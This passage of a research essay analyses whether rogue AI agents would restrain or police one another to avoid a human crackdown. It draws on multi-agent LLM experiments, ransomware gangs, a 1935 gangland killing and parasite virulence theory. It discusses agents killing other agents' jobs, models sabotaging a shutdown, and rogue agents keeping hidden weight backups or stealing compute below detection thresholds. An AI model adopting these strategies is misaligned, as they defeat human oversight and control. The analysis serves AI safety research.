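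As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Teams of four therefore had roughly three active agents, and teams of sixteen had between two and four, so adding members barely changed the number of active agents. If policing worked the same way, a group of 1,000 rogue agents might have hardly more active guards than a group of ten.

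Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. However, the interfering agents were competing for computing time and had no rule-breaker to punish.

In the computing setting, every version of a team with a leader did better than the leaderless team, even when the leader could only give advice. Having a leader did not help when agents arranged group meals and trips. There, special requests nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but it had read them before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers reran failed attempts with Opus 5. When only a leader could place the order, 47% of the reruns succeeded, about the same as when rerunning them unchanged. When agents could not order until they had read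 their messages, 73% succeeded. An agent on the July message board that allowed 40 seconds for a veto could likewise have acted without reading the objections. Rogue agents would need a similar block on drastic actions to make vetoes reliable, and a defector could presumably remove the block from its own machine.

### A penalty that everyone shares

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with something close to a collective sanction. Six players each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. The pool must reach 120 by the end, so the fair share is 20 units per player. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

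A small shortfall can wipe out most of what the players expect to keep. Suppose p is 90%. If all six players pay 20, each keeps 20. If one pays only 18, the pool misses its target by 2. The defector then expects to keep 2.2, and the other five expect to keep 2 each.

Most of the five models cooperated, but apparently not because of the risk. Four paid roughly the fair share at every risk above zero, and four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. In separate questions, several models correctly identified the more profitable strategy at each level of risk, but kept paying about the same amount. When the models were told that only their own earnings mattered, payments at zero risk mostly fell. Under those instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

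The condition g > qL therefore describes most of these agents poorly. An agent that holds back out of habit will do so even when the threat of a crackdown is weak. But making a crackdown more likely would not make it more careful, and a single line in its instructions might remove the habit.

Huynh and colleagues also mixed two models in the same group. A single player that stopped paying in the last round often ruined a group whose other members had paid exactly their fair share, but groups that had overpaid could make up the shortfall. Rogue agents could leave a similar margin by stealing much less than humans would tolerate, so that one reckless theft would not push the total over the limit.

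It is unclear whether such habits would survive competition. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write selfish and public-spirited strategies as code, which let them simulate groups of up to 256 players. The players were anonymous and knew only how many others had cooperated. In one test, simulated users copied whichever strategies earned the most. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish strategies that left everybody worse off.

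Huynh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In a population of six, copying the highest earners favoured the model that contributed least, but in a population of 30 it favoured a model that contributed exactly its share, as long as the risk was at least moderate.

The two results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the group that shared each outcome. In Huynh and colleagues' population of 30, only six players at a time shared a penalty, so groups with a free-rider could fail while others did well. A crackdown on every rogue agent in the world resembles Willis and colleagues' setup. If humans instead penalised only the agents at one hosting company, careful groups could outlast reckless ones, and restraint might spread.

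### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether agents would spend their own tokens to discipline each other. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally, so the group did best if everybody contributed everything, but each agent did best by contributing nothing. Agents could join a group whose members had 20 more tokens for rewarding or punishing each other. One token bought either a reward of 1 or a fine of 3.

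The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment. Free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
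| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Rewards do little to restrain a defector that wants something the group cannot give it.

The two o1 models, which reason at length before answering, free-rode far more than the ordinary chat models. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, had no free-riders at its medium setting and usually contributed about half its tokens. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each, and all of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. The experiment cannot show whether the power to punish raised contributions, because agents chose whether to join the group that had it.

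Two studies from 2026 compared groups with and without punishment, and found that punishment mostly failed to help. Both used groups of four. Each token an agent contributed returned 0.4 to every member of the group, and an agent could pay 1 to take 3 from another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with small open-weight models. Agents paid to punish in nearly every run (the median across models was 97%), but final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

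Teo (2026) suggests why in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model. The option to punish reduced final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas in human experiments it raised them by about 12. Agents of three of the six sizes tended to punish the highest contributors. This did not seem to be revenge, since agents punished more in one round did not punish more in the next.

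If Teo's figures count punishment points, agents using the seven-billion-parameter version were fined about 1.6 for each extra token they contributed, on top of the 0.6 they lost by contributing it. Agents using the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors instead, so an extra token saved about 0.75 in fines. This made contributing slightly profitable, but contributions still fell a little. So these agents may have been bad both at choosing whom to punish and at responding to punishment.

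*Avalon-M1* (2026) provides a counter-example. It tested copies of one model at successive stages of training. Without punishment, the agents contributed 81% of their tokens at one stage and only 31% at a later one. When punishment was available, they contributed 94% to 97% at every stage. Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation among AI agents, at least when they are copies of one suitably trained model.

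A rogue population would probably contain models of both kinds. Punishing the wrong agents would be worse than doing nothing, because it would use up resources and leave harmless agents with less to lose. Defectors are easy to identify in these games because every agent can see who contributed what. If agents still punish the wrong targets, they are unlikely to do better when logs are falsified and accounts are anonymous.

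### Checking on each other

Before agents can punish anyone, they have to notice that something is wrong and treat it as their problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating even the 27 sickest patients out of 100 would bring the average to $1,445.

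Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. How an agent behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

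On the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a team leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it once they noticed. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

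The most obvious remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's work, sometimes with a focus on safety, and gave them a group chat, which partly helped two of the models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code, worked better but unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements, although on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

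A safety lead could counter second-order free-riding, because every agent would know whose job it was to act. But these teams had a manager to appoint the lead, and their members all shared a goal. Rogue agents would have to agree on a lead and give it access to their machines, and they might appoint a defector. No agent in these teams was trying to cause harm, so the experiment tests whether agents notice a shared failure but not whether they would confront a culprit.

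There is less evidence on whether agents report each other, and it is mixed. Rehm cites earlier research in which models sabotaged a human operator's attempt to shut down another model, with no material loss to themselves. An agent inclined to protect other agents might also shield a defector. In Vaid's swarm experiments, however, some honest agents warned others about cheating.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, memory and computers in February 2026, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Unsafe practices spread from agent to agent. Libellous claims did too, which suggests that a system for warning other agents about defectors could also spread false accusations. The agents rarely started anything on their own, even when told to act autonomously, and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions,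 so agents like these would make poor guards. However, the researchers were looking for failures and did not measure how common they were.

The same study mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where 2.6 million agents registered within weeks. Moltbook might let researchers observe agents enforcing norms outside a laboratory, but a rebuke from one agent to another would be hard to interpret, because the rebuking agent's owner might have told it what to post.

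### An experiment that combines the pieces

None of these experiments combines a shared penalty, a defector and the power to stop or punish the defector. Huynh and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but its players cannot punish anyone.

A combined experiment could reuse the payoffs from the earlier examples. Each agent starts with 10 units and may attack in any round for a gain of 2, which it keeps. Each attack that goes ahead has a 50% chance of causing a crackdown. Some agents are defectors, with instructions to attack at some point. Before an attack takes effect, everybody receives a tip that names a suspect, and any agent can pay 2 units to block that suspect for the round. The researchers would vary five things:

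| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Group size | 8, 32 or 128 agents |
| Defectors | None, one, or a quarter of the group |
| Traceability | The tip names the real attacker 20% or 80% of the time |
| Penalty | The crackdown takes 10 units from everybody, or only from the attacker |
| Policing | Agents can block a suspect, or cannot |

These settings make 72 combinations. With 40 groups for each, the experiment would probably detect a difference if the share of groups that avoid a crackdown fell from 80% to 50%. It would need about 161,000 agents, roughly eight times as many as Vaid used. Having models write their strategies as code, as Willis and colleagues did, would make the largest groups practical to run.

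When everyone shares the penalty and tips are 80% accurate, blocking a suspect saves each bystander an expected 4 units. But each would rather someone else gave up the 2 units that blocking requires. If the bystanders cannot coordinate, a single attack should therefore go unopposed about 45% of the time in a group of 8 and just under 50% of the time in a group of 128. If larger groups left attacks unopposed much more often than this, free-riding alone could not explain it, and the cause might be the inactivity that Paliskara and colleagues saw in large teams.

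When tips are only 20% accurate, blocking saves each bystander just 1 unit, so the bystanders would need to share the cost. When only the attacker is penalized, any agents that still paid to block would be policing out of habit, much like Huynh and colleagues' players, who contributed even when there was no risk.

A variation could test whether small groups police themselves better. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game in which ten players in two groups draw on one pool but can punish only members of their own group. Adding a shared penalty to that game would show whether each group controls its own defectors or leaves that to the other group.

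The researchers would have to choose the wording as carefully as the payoffs. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of two listed actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so the researchers would have to vary the order and avoid loaded words such as "attack". A model also may not treat losing 10 imaginary units as a loss. The units could instead buy computing time for a task that each agent has to finish, so that a crackdown would take away something the agent needs.

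## Criminals and parasites that depend on a host

Ransomware gangs and parasites depend on a host, somewhat as rogue AI agents would depend on humans. A gang needs companies that can pay and governments that don't try too hard to catch it, and a parasite needs a living host. Each shares its host with many others, so one that goes too far can harm them all. Neither is a close match for a population of AI agents, but both have a history we can study.

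### How criminals reacted to Colonial Pipeline

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Groups such as DarkSide rent theirs to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins and give the group a share of the proceeds. On 7 May 2021, an attack with DarkSide's ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carried fuel for about 45% of the US East Coast, according to The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads*. The outage lasted six days and caused fuel shortages.

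On Monday, DarkSide posted a statement saying its goal was to make money, "and not creating problems for society". It promised to check each company that its affiliates wanted to attack (Fortune, 2021). By Friday, before this promise could be tested, DarkSide had announced that it was closing because somebody had seized its servers and emptied the account it used to pay affiliates (Krebs on Security, 2021).

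Two forums where gangs recruited affiliates also banned ransomware advertising, XSS on 13 May and Exploit a day later. The XSS administrator complained about hype and noise, but *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban* and other ReliaQuest coverage suggest that both forums mainly feared police attention. The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* counted RaidForums as the third, but ReliaQuest found that the RaidForums administrator had been joking about a ban.

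XSS and Exploit deleted their existing recruitment threads, and ReliaQuest said they "sort of" enforced the ban afterwards. Another large gang, REvil, announced within minutes that it was leaving XSS and would soon operate privately, as *Russian language hacking forum bans ransomware related ads* reports. That same week, the Babuk gang published 250 gigabytes of data from the Washington, D.C. police. Flashpoint's *After Ransomware Ads Are Banned On Cybercrime Forums* describes gangs recruiting on other platforms instead. When authorities later seized RAMP, a forum that gangs used, Rapid7 found a new forum advertising that it allowed ransomware, while XSS and Exploit still formally prohibited it.

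The forums banned ransomware more to protect themselves than to police it. They lost some advertising and drew less attention, but the gangs kept their software, affiliates and victims. It's unclear whether the bans prevented any attacks.

DarkSide's closure may not have been much of a punishment either. The gang itself was the source of the story that its servers had been seized, and a later version of its statement said nobody had been arrested. CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape* found new infrastructure for other tools that the same operators used. In November 2021 a gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat, appeared, and infocybersafety's *FBI, CISA warn US hospitals of targeted BlackCat ransomware attacks* (2024), a repost of a news story, links it to DarkSide. If that link is right, the gang that brought the crackdown on everybody was back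 within six months under another name. By September 2023, according to the FBI, ALPHV had collected at least $300 million from more than 1,000 victims.

Verdict reports that DarkSide's ransomware left alone any system whose language was set to Russian, and that the gang avoided targets in the former Soviet Union. A plausible reason is that it feared the authorities there more than it feared the FBI. In the condition for restraint, q and L were high for attacks on those countries and lower for attacks on the United States. Rogue AI agents might likewise spare a country that tolerates them and attack the rest, in which case dependence on humans would protect only some humans.

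### LockBit apologises and ALPHV drops its limits

On 18 December 2022, an affiliate of the gang LockBit attacked SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. ITPro's *LockBit issues rare apology for Toronto SickKids ransomware attack* dates LockBit's apology to 30 December. The gang gave the hospital a free tool to unlock its files and said it had expelled the affiliate for breaking its rules.

LockBit's rules allowed some attacks on medical institutions, despite its apology for the one on SickKids. According to Cyber Daily, affiliates could not lock the data of medical institutions where that might cause deaths. But teiss' *LockBit apologises for ransomware attack on SickKids, releases free decryptor* quotes a policy telling them to attack medical institutions "very carefully and selectively".

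The punishment came late, after the hospital had restored half of its priority systems by 29 December. *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor* (2022) notes that LockBit never explained the delay. Outsiders had no obvious way to check that the affiliate had gone or to stop it from joining another gang. Fox, in *LockBit ransomware group 'apologizes' for children's hospital cyberattack*, reports that experts wondered whether the gang was acting on principle or protecting its image with recruits. Whether the gang will show restraint again depends less on which motive it had than on whether that motive lasts. A gang that keeps 20% of its affiliates' earnings has a lasting reason to avoid a scandal.

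LockBit could cut off an affiliate and undo some of the damage only because it controlled the software. Rogue agents might also be able to cut off a defector, but they usually couldn't reverse its attack.

In early December 2023, the FBI seized ALPHV's infrastructure and gained access to the control panel that its affiliates used. CPO Magazine reports that this gang, by contrast, "unseized" its servers and lifted its restrictions on attacking critical infrastructure, including healthcare. According to the February 2024 update of *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory by CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the US health department, ALPHV's administrator posted a message encouraging affiliates to attack hospitals. Healthcare then became the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data the gang leaked from mid-December. The agencies thought the post was the likely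 reason.

On 21 February 2024, a cyberattack hit Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Prompts Cybersecurity Advisory* reports that the attack has been attributed to ALPHV.

Did the crackdown weaken restraint? It probably weakened ALPHV's rules, since the administrator's post came straight after the police action and told affiliates to do what the gang had previously restricted. There are at least three possible reasons:

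- The FBI was already after the gang for more than 1,000 attacks, so attacking a hospital added little to what it could lose.
- The administrator may have wanted revenge.
- Affiliates had reason to leave a gang whose control panel the FBI had read, and looser rules might have persuaded some to stay.

On any of these accounts, the crackdown hurt the gang without disabling it and left it more dangerous to hospitals. Stigler's marginal deterrence is meant to avoid roughly this problem.

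It is harder to say how much behaviour changed. Healthcare was the most common sector among the 70 victims, but it could still have made up less than half of them, and the advisory gives no earlier figure for comparison. Leak sites also mostly list victims who refused to pay, so the count could have risen because hospitals became less willing to pay. ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA* notes that gangs had broken promises to spare healthcare before, though it describes ALPHV's focus on the sector as fairly new. The Change Healthcare attack is weak evidence of a change because it was a single attack, and a rule protecting hospitals might not have covered a company that handles payments and doesn't treat patients.

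### The killing of Dutch Schultz

There are few reported cases of criminals killing one of their own to prevent a crackdown. The best known is the killing of Dutch Schultz, a New York gangster whose gambling business was a target of the special prosecutor Thomas Dewey in 1935. In the usual account, which HistoryNet tells in detail, Schultz asked a syndicate of leading gangsters to have Dewey killed. They had somebody follow Dewey for four mornings and planned the murder, but decided against going through with it. "We will all burn if Dewey is knocked off," said Louis "Lepke" Buchalter, one of the bosses. Schultz said he would kill Dewey himself. On 23 October, gunmen shot Schultz in a restaurant in Newark, and he died the next day.

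If true, this is the kind of policing a rogue population would need, because the syndicate stopped the defector before the attack. There is good evidence that somebody had threatened Dewey. Crime Library's *Dutch Schultz* reports that Dewey's wife received threatening calls and that J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, wrote to warn him about rumours of a $25,000 price on his head.

The evidence about the syndicate's motive is much weaker. It comes mainly from hitmen who turned informer in 1940 and from later books, which disagree. In a version attributed to the boss Lucky Luciano, a six-hour meeting about Schultz's plot ended with a vote to kill him. The prosecutor Burton Turkus described a discussion about Dewey that was separate from Schultz's troubles and broke off for a week so that those involved could think. The Mob Museum's *‘Beer Baron’ Dutch Schultz gunned down 90 years ago* adds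 that the only man convicted of the killing pleaded no contest, so no jury had to decide whether the story was true. The bullet that killed Schultz was a .45, while the gunmen reportedly carried .38s, so one of his own bodyguards may have hit him.

The other gangsters also had simpler reasons to want him dead. They had divided up much of his business while he was on trial for tax evasion, and once he was acquitted he might want it back. EBSCO's *Dutch Schultz* says they saw him as unstable and his businesses as worth absorbing. Fear of a crackdown may well have been one motive among several.

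Second-order free-riding is less of a problem if whoever stops a defector can keep its property. Rogue agents could similarly fund policing by seizing a defector's money and processor time. But they would then have a reason to accuse rich agents of planning attacks, even when those agents were innocent.

The syndicate also had advantages that rogue agents might lack: its members knew Schultz personally, and he told them what he intended to do. Even so, killing him did little to protect them. Dewey sent Luciano to prison in 1936 and later helped to convict other bosses. He said he had known nothing of the plot beyond vague threats, so the gangsters could not earn credit with him by policing their own members.

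### Why mixed infections favour greedier parasites

Biologists have a more exact theory of when restraint fails. They call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence, and in mathematical models it usually means the extra rate at which infected hosts die. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, give the standard expression for how many new infections one infected host causes:

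R₀ = βS / (μ + ν + γ).

Here β is the rate at which the parasite spreads on contact and S is the density of hosts that can catch it. The infection ends when the host dies of other causes (at rate μ), dies of the infection (ν) or recovers (γ). A parasite that multiplies faster usually spreads more readily, which raises β, but also kills its host sooner, which raises ν. The theory assumes that a parasite can't both spread fast and keep its host infected for long, so a parasite alone in its host does best at some intermediate level of harm.

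This changes when several strains share a host. *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence* (Frank, 1992) assumes that each strain's spread depends on its own behaviour, while the host's death rate depends on the whole mixture of strains. Like the attacker in the externality example, a strain that exploits the host more heavily gets all the extra spread but shares the increased risk of the host's death with the other strains.

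As an example, let μ + γ = 1 and S = 1, and let a strain with virulence ν spread at a rate of ν/(1 + ν). Alone, it does best at ν = 1, where R₀ is 0.25. Suppose two unrelated strains share a host equally. If both have a virulence of 1, each still scores 0.25. If one increases its virulence to 2, the host's death rate from infection rises to the average of 1.5, and the more virulent strain scores 0.267 while the milder one scores 0.2. The milder strain then does better by increasing its virulence to 2 as well, but both end up at 0.222, less than the 0.25 they started with.

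How far this goes depends on relatedness, which here means the share r of a host's parasites that belong to a strain's own kind. In this example, the level of virulence at which no strain gains by changing is 1/r.

| Unrelated strains, in equal numbers | Relatedness (r) | Virulence that evolves | Infections that kill the host | Each strain's success, compared with one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
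| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 91% | 33% |

The exact figures depend on the formula chosen for β, but the direction of the effect follows from Frank's assumptions. Relatedness favours restraint because a strain that spares the host mostly benefits copies of itself.

Martin Nowak and Robert May reached a similar conclusion in 1994 with a different argument. In their model, a more harmful strain that arrives later can take over a host completely. A strain that restrains itself to keep the host alive may then benefit only the competitor that displaces it. As a result, evolution pushes virulence above the level at which the parasite would spread best.

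Rogue agents on a hijacked machine would be like strains of a parasite in one host. They would compete for processor time, and they would lose the machine when its owner noticed and wiped it. Selection could favor restraint or greed even if the agents didn't care about each other. If they were all copies of the same model, a tendency to take little would keep the machine available for more copies with that tendency. If the machine held ten different models, the greediest might get most of the processor time before the owner intervened.

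### What the experiments found

Mixed infections often do more harm, but this alone doesn't confirm the theory, because a mixture may be harder for the host to fight even if no strain has become greedier. The theory also requires greedy strains to beat restrained ones and to spread better as a result.

Experiments with *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a malaria parasite of rodents, mostly support it. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* reports that the more virulent strains suppressed or eliminated milder ones early in mixed infections, and passed more successfully to mosquitoes. The result held in mice with different genes and in mice that already had some immunity.

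A related parasite, *Plasmodium yoelii*, behaved differently. Abkallo, Tangena and colleagues (2015), in *Within-host Competition Does Not Select for Virulence in Malaria Parasites*, infected mice with strains of it. Neither a mild strain nor an intermediate one killed any mice on its own, but together they killed three out of four. The intermediate strain dominated at first, and for ten days the researchers couldn't detect the mild one. Then the mild strain returned and eliminated its competitor, presumably because the host's immune system had attacked the faster-growing strain.

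Virulence didn't help with transmission either. Three days after infection, every mosquito that fed on mice with the mild strain became infected, compared with 56% for the most virulent strain. Each group had only four mice, though a repeat of the experiment gave similar results. When the most virulent strain shared a mouse with the mild one, it took over and killed the mouse by day five, before the mild strain could recover.

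So mixing strains can kill the host without benefiting the strain that exploits it more. *Intra-host dynamics of mixed species malaria parasite infections in mice and mosquitoes* reports a more extreme case with two different species. Neither *P. yoelii* nor *P. vinckei* killed any mice on its own, but infection with both killed all of them, and *P. yoelii* grew less well in the mixture than alone.

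*The expression and evolution of virulence in multiple infections* (Ben-Ami and Routtu, 2013) studied a bacterium that infects water fleas. A strain's relative virulence was a good predictor of how well it competed, but a strain could also gain an advantage by starting in larger numbers. Similarly, a large population of careful AI agents might hold out against a few greedy newcomers.

Some theorists instead expect multiple infections to favour milder parasites. Schjørring and Koella (2003), in *Sub-lethal effects of pathogens can lead to the evolution of lower virulence*, found in simulations that this can happen once harm short of death is taken into account. *Evolution of virulence* lists two more models with this result. In one, parasites have to produce something together to exploit the host, so each strain may leave the work to the others, and the host suffers less.

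This last possibility matters for rogue agents because attacks differ in how many agents they require. One agent can steal processor time, so competition would encourage such theft. Shutting down a power grid might require hundreds of agents to cooperate, and agents with different goals might never do so. A more varied population could therefore commit more small offences and fewer large ones.

Data from humans are also mixed. According to *Close kinship within multiple-genotype malaria parasite infections*, people with several strains of malaria are not consistently sicker. The theory could still hold if the strains in one person are usually close relatives, unlike the unrelated strains that researchers tend to combine in mice. *Multiple Infections by the Anther Smut Pathogen Are Frequent* found related strains of a fungus sharing a host plant. But this explanation for the malaria data was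 offered after the fact and needs its own test. Cressler and colleagues complain more generally that experiments seldom measure the quantities in the models, and that direct demonstrations of the basic trade-off are surprisingly rare.

### Parasites that need their host less

There is stronger evidence that parasites are milder when they depend more on their host's survival. Some parasites pass from parent to offspring, so they need the host to live long enough to reproduce. Cressler and colleagues find strong support, including from experiments, for the prediction that more transmission of this kind leads to lower virulence. More transmission between unrelated hosts leads to higher virulence.

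A parasite that can survive for a long time outside a host should evolve to do its host more harm. A comparison of 16 human respiratory parasites fits this idea. Smallpox and tuberculosis survive well outside the body and kill many of the people they infect, whereas common cold viruses do neither. But a study of 16 viruses that infect bacteria found the reverse, with the longer-lasting viruses doing less harm. Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested the idea by directly changing how a parasite spreads through the environment.

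For an AI agent, the counterpart would be a copy of its weights on a disk that nobody knows about. The copy needs no electricity until somebody or something starts it. An agent with many such copies still depends on humans in the long run, but it could lose every running copy in a crackdown and come back later. Its L is lower than that of an agent without backups, even if both are equally far from self-sufficiency.

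### Where the comparisons hold

The table sets out whether the features that shaped each case would also be present among rogue agents.

| Feature | Ransomware gangs | Schultz's syndicate | Parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Partly: an agent that controls shared hardware could expel others | No: rogue agents have no board that they all recognise | Yes: parasites have no leaders either |
| Safe havens | Yes: agents could also run where the authorities leave them alone | Partly: agents might bribe officials, as gangsters did | Partly: hidden backups resemble parasites that survive outside a host |
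| Reputation | Yes: a gang or an agent can return under a new name | No: the bosses had known Schultz for years | No: agents can keep records of each other, but strains cannot |
| Speed | Partly: the forums took about a week to react, and agents might take minutes | No: the syndicate debated for weeks | Partly: both can multiply in days, but agents can change their behaviour without evolving |
| Copying | Partly: gangs can copy their software but not their hackers | No: gangsters can't copy themselves | Yes: both can fill a host with relatives |
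| Foresight | Yes: both can expect a crackdown, though they may misjudge it | Yes: Lepke predicted one | No: parasites can't anticipate anything |

Parasites differ from rogue agents in having many separate hosts. When a mixture of strains exploits one host so heavily that it dies, milder strains in other hosts survive and spread, which is why evolution can favour restraint. A worldwide crackdown on rogue agents would leave no careful population elsewhere to replace the reckless one.

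Selection could not make agents avoid a crackdown of that kind, so they would have to foresee it. The criminals could look ahead, but they often changed their rules only after something had gone wrong. DarkSide banned attacks on funeral homes and crematoria because it regretted an affiliate's attack, and XSS allowed ransomware advertising until Colonial Pipeline shut down.
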